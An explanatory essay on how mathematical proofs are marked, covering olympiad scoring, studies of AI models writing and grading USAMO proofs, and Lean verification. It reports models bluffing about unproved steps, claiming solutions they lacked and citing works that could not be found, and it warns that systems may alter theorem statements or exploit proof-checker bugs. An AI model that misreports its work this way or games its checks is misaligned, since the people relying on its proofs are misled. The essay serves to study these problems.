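A proof's conclusion depends on every step, so small error rates compound quickly. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance falls to about 36%. For a 90% chance of a correct proof, each step must be about 99.5% reliable. A list of 20 separate facts, each 95% reliable, would contain 19 true ones on average, and a reader could still use most of it.

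In practice, a false step in a proof does not always void the rest. A mathematician can go back and check a doubtful step, and some errors do no harm because nothing later depends on them. Others are easy to fix. A marker therefore has to decide both whether there is an error and how it affects the argument.

### Seven points for a solution

Markers at mathematical olympiads, which are proof competitions for school students, have a detailed tradition for this. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its US counterpart, the USAMO, each of the six problems is worth seven points. Evan Chen, in *Contest Rules FAQs*, who has marked at the IMO, summarises the scale:

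| Score | What the contestant has done |
|---|---|
| 7 | Solved the problem |
| 6 | Made a tiny slip that they could repair |
| 5 | Left a small gap or made a mistake that isn't central |
| 2 | Made a lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Made significant progress |
| 0 | Done "busy work", tried special cases or written a lot |

Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. Markers first decide whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem, then deduct a little from a solution or award a little to a failed attempt. If a problem has two halves, each half alone might earn two points and both together seven, which markers describe as "2 + 2 = 7".

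The US Ersatz Math Olympiad once asked for all whole numbers *n* such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* divisors. The marking scheme, reproduced in Evan Chen's *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), gave no points for the correct list of numbers by itself. A contestant who wrongly claimed that every power of 2 works, but handled the other cases correctly, lost only one point and could still score six.

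Deductions applied only to attempts worth more than two points. A contestant who was far from a solution could therefore include a false statement and still keep the points for progress, as under positive marking.

A repairable error is one that a contestant could easily fix once someone pointed it out. On another problem, students lost one point for assuming that certain coefficients were whole numbers when they could have been fractions. But a common wrong approach to the same problem relied on a false claim. That error was fatal because no small correction would have fixed the approach, and the contestant still needed the main idea.

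Evan Chen prefers to give points for applying a theorem and drawing a conclusion from it, not for naming it. In the FAQs, he also warns contestants about writing "it's easy to see" that something is true, because the marker then has to ask whether the student knows why it is true or is "bluffing".

He wants incomplete attempts to earn no more than about two points, so that a contestant with partial work on several problems doesn't beat one who has solved a problem. That could still happen, since two points on each of six problems would total 12. The limit may also discourage students who work hard and score almost nothing. The IMO is more generous with partial credit than American contests.

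### *Proof or Bluff?*

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this scale to mark proofs by 11 AI models. Leading models were already doing about as well as top human contestants in competitions that asked only for a number. Each model tried each of the six problems of the 2025 USAMO four times. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs, two per problem. They wrote their own marking schemes because the USAMO doesn't publish official ones.

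The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven models averaged two points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. Among the top four, only Gemini was released before the problems became public, so the others could have been trained on them.

Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed a solution. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof. Some models checked a pattern in a few small cases and stated that it always held. Others called a crucial step "trivial". In all four attempts at problem 6, Gemini cited works that the researchers couldn't find.

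The instructions required every step of the proof and offered no credit for admitting failure, so the models had no more reason to abstain than on most other AI benchmarks.

Petrov and colleagues also asked three models to mark the proofs, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table shows the average totals out of 42 for some of the contestants.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
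|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own proofs almost 22 times as many points as the human judges did. It also ranked QwQ first, although the judges had placed that model near the bottom. A harsher scale couldn't have corrected these grades, because the ranking was wrong too.

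The best grader, o4-mini, overrated the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Petrov and colleagues call this a bias towards OpenAI, which also makes o4-mini. But they also found that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear proofs, so o4-mini may have been responding to clarity. To test this, the researchers could have used one model to rewrite all the proofs in the same style before marking.

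### From olympiads to open problems

These scores are now out of date. At the IMO in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). AFP (2025) reported that three former IMO medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs. *MathArena* (2025) found that the models then available to the public scored below 40% on the same problems.

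A year later, models from the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei got full marks. RedNote submitted its proofs to the IMO's organisers for marking. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* notes that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

A good student can solve an olympiad problem in a few hours. The First Proof project uses problems from current research whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems. Experts counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got "six or seven" right. The count was uncertain because some proofs were close to the threshold. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called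 grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task".

First Proof introduced a penalty for wrong proofs in its third batch, in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could get a negative score, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result got zero. The rule accounts for the work of reading a wrong proof, which penalties in multiple-choice tests don't need to do. It also encourages systems to acknowledge that a proof is incomplete, which the 2025 USAMO test did not.

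*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists results for a ten-problem test on which each proof scored from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a wrong proof loses a point and a correct one earns a point, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, and three were correct. It avoided possible penalties on the other five problems but earned no points on them. ProofCouncil must have solved at least four of those five, though it could search the web and Siege apparently could not.

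AI has also proved results that no mathematician had proved before. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

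Someone reading one line a second without a break would need almost 200 days to read a proof of about 17 million lines. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that every line was right would be about one in 24 million. Nobody could trust such a proof without a computer to check it.

### Can models mark proofs now?

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, and there are too many for experts to mark. Grader models have improved since *Proof or Bluff?*, but they still make large errors in recent tests.

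Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted errors in them, such as using a lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one) without justifying it. They chose each error to lose a particular number of points. This is a good test of whether a grader notices one bad step, because much of the surrounding text comes from a correct proof.

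The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, with larger disagreements counting for more. Agreement between two experts who marked the 48 proofs was 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 under standard prompting. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Three of the four models the researchers examined most closely marked too generously, even when given the solution and marking scheme. Each model marked each proof 16 times, and its most common grade counted. Kimi K2.5 gave about 2.2 points too many out of seven, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. These aren't the strongest models of late 2026, so a current model might do better. The proofs also came from only six problems.

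Fluent writing seems to make a fatal error in a proof harder for a model to notice, much as it can hide ignorance from a tired marker. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 cases in which a grader and the experts disagreed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, the proof had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. These were only the worst disagreements, so the figure doesn't show how often graders accept polished but wrong proofs.

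A reference solution and a marking scheme usually make grading more accurate. With neither, the grader in that study overscored weak proofs, those that experts had given 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. It was poor at judging partial progress. The choice of scheme may matter less, since the grades fell within one point of the experts' 70.0% of the time with a scheme written by one model and 70.4% with a scheme written by another.

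But the extra material doesn't help every model. In Ospanov and colleagues' test, some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed more with the experts when given only the problem and the proof. They often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. The graders in *Proof or Bluff?* also had a scheme and a solution, but two of them still gave, on average, roughly four times as many points as the judges.

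*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) found that models could reliably flag wrong proofs, even subtly wrong ones, but were poor at assigning partial credit. Models may therefore be more useful to an examiner who only needs to know whether a proof is correct than to one who needs a mark out of seven. To award that mark, a model has to judge whether the error can be repaired and how much of the argument still holds.

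Ospanov and colleagues brought models' marks closer to the experts' by having a model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly judged how fair the defences were, concentrating on the most promising grades. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average overrating fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. Qwen3.5-27B also agreed with the experts more, but its marks went from 1.8 points too generous to one point too harsh. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't be used to check a proof of something new.

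Another approach is to use two graders and keep the lower score. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* describes a leaderboard that does this. If each grader misses a fatal error 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if each wrongly marks down 10% of correct proofs, 19% of correct proofs will lose points. The benefit shrinks if a polished style leads both graders to miss the same errors.

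### What Lean can settle

The style of a proof doesn't affect a proof checker's result. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes proof checkers as non-AI software that checks whether a logical argument proves the stated claim. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Lean would reject step 4 of the proof that 2 = 1, because the rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero.

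All-or-nothing marking is stricter than any rule an olympiad uses. In a Lean forum discussion (Myers and Rute, 2025), Joseph Myers said that formal proofs were easier to mark if the only possible scores were 0 and 7. Under this rule, an error that would lose a contestant one point makes the whole proof fail, much like a criterion that overrides a rubric's total. Petrov and colleagues consider this too punitive for reasoning that is mostly correct.

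Rejecting a whole proof for one false step does less harm when the author can try again. A student in an exam hands in one script, but an AI system can run the proof checker Lean, see which step failed and repair it. Guessing is also harmless here, because Lean rejects wrong attempts and no expert has to read them.

But Myers added the condition that the formal statement of the problem has to be correct. Lean checks the proof against the statement in the file, which may differ from what its author meant. If someone accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Smaller mistakes can be harder to see. For example, in Lean's ordinary whole numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

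Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need extra care. Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asked contestants to determine all *k* for which a certain expression is always a whole number. A system could define its answer as "the set of all *k* for which this expression is always a whole number" and prove it correct in one line, so a person has to decide that this doesn't count as an answer.

An AI system can also change the theorem statement or add an assumption, by mistake or because this makes the proof easier. Myers warned that during training, systems can discover bugs in whatever process checks their proofs. In *Updates* (2026), the blogger gasstationmanager therefore recommends keeping theorem statements in separate files and using other tools to compare the finished proof with them. People then need to read only the statements and the definitions behind them, which are usually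 far shorter than the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis has not been proved, but its statement is already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added it in their paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Fixing the statement in advance, like writing a marking key before reading the scripts, prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit a particular answer.

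A correct Lean proof doesn't show that its author understands it, so the STOC conference wants authors to explain their papers on video.

### Useful ideas in unfinished proofs

Lean also can't determine how many points an unfinished proof deserves. It can check any smaller result that the author has fully proved, so an examiner could write some of the items on a marking scheme as formal statements. In the problem about the divisors of 2ⁿ − 1, contestants earned two points for proving that one of several factors had to be a square. Lean could check that proof, but a person would have to decide that it deserved two points, and how many to give for any promising approach the scheme didn't include.

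An idea that nobody has yet turned into a proof is harder still to mark. In its third batch, First Proof gave an honest partial result zero for correctness, the same as a blank page. That rule is sensible for counting solved problems, but it is a poor guide to what a mathematician would want to read. Just before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster reported progress of his own with Alpöge. Their work built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which was valuable before anyone had a complete solution.
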